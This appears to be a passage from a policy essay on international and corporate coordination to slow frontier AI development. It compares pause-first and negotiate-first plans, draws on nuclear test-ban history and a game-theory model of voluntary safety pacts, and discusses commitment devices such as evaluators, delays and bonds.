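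American presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, so a new president could leave an AI treaty even if most legislators supported the treaty. Congress could make that harder with a law like the one it passed in 2023, which bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

### Pause first or negotiate first

Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He argues for pausing before negotiating, which would allow time for talks and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

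Amodei considers a pause infeasible. He also argues that AI promises great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His plan calls for evaluators and limits on the pace of AI in democracies, and lastly a deal with China that keeps American restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, though he does not insist on that order.

They disagree mainly about how much extra time safety research needs. If it needs only a year or two, as Amodei suggests, America may be able to gain much of that time alone. If it needs many years, no plan works without China, and an early pause is more useful as an opening offer.

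Both plans leave a reluctant government an excuse. Under Lifland's plan, it could decide after one difficult meeting that China was determined to race. Under Amodei's, it could keep waiting for an agreement before slowing down much. Lifland's plan would be harder to evade if the government said beforehand what China would have to do, and by when, for the pause to continue.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support for each. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had not agreed on one when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere,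 in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not agree on inspections. A ban on AI research would have a similar problem, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

### When voluntary pacts with penalties help

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each company either takes precautions or skips them. Companies that skip them move faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains.

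- If the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, the companies do better overall when everyone skips the precautions.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they do better when everyone takes them, but competition pushes them to be careless.
- Above 78 per cent, the danger is enough to make them careful.

Companies can sign a pact to be careful, and signatories that cheat are slowed down as punishment. A pact helps most in the middle range. The most successful signatories are careful only with companies that have also signed, so outsiders gain no advantage over them, and they punish any partner that cheats. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies sign and cheat anyway. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

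The model may overstate the appeal of pacts, because its companies always know who cheated. In the model, a disaster also harms only the careless company. If a disaster harmed everyone, letting companies opt out and take risks would be much harder to justify.

Real AI companies also need a punishment that slows a rival without hurting the companies that impose it. They could agree in advance that chip suppliers would stop deliveries to a company that cheated, but such a deal might break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

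### What could start within months

Commitment devices that companies control can start quickly. Anthropic had evaluators at work within three months of promising them, and it didn't need anyone's permission for its 14-day wait. Companies could also start logging their chip use before a law required it, which would let auditors find the gaps early.

AI Futures Project thinks the American government could, with very little preparation, require companies to slow down, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers. But a new law would have to pass Congress, and a president could veto it.

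A licensing agency would probably take years to work well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which attacks companies must report. Treaties can take longer. For example, countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect in 1997. The White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could give the two governments practice at sharing information before they attempt inspections.

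Most devices that companies can adopt quickly are also easy to drop. A bond is an exception, since a company can arrange one in weeks but would lose the money if it changed its mind. Anthropic could deposit a large sum and agree to forfeit it if METR found that researchers had used a new model to improve future ones before the 14 days were over.
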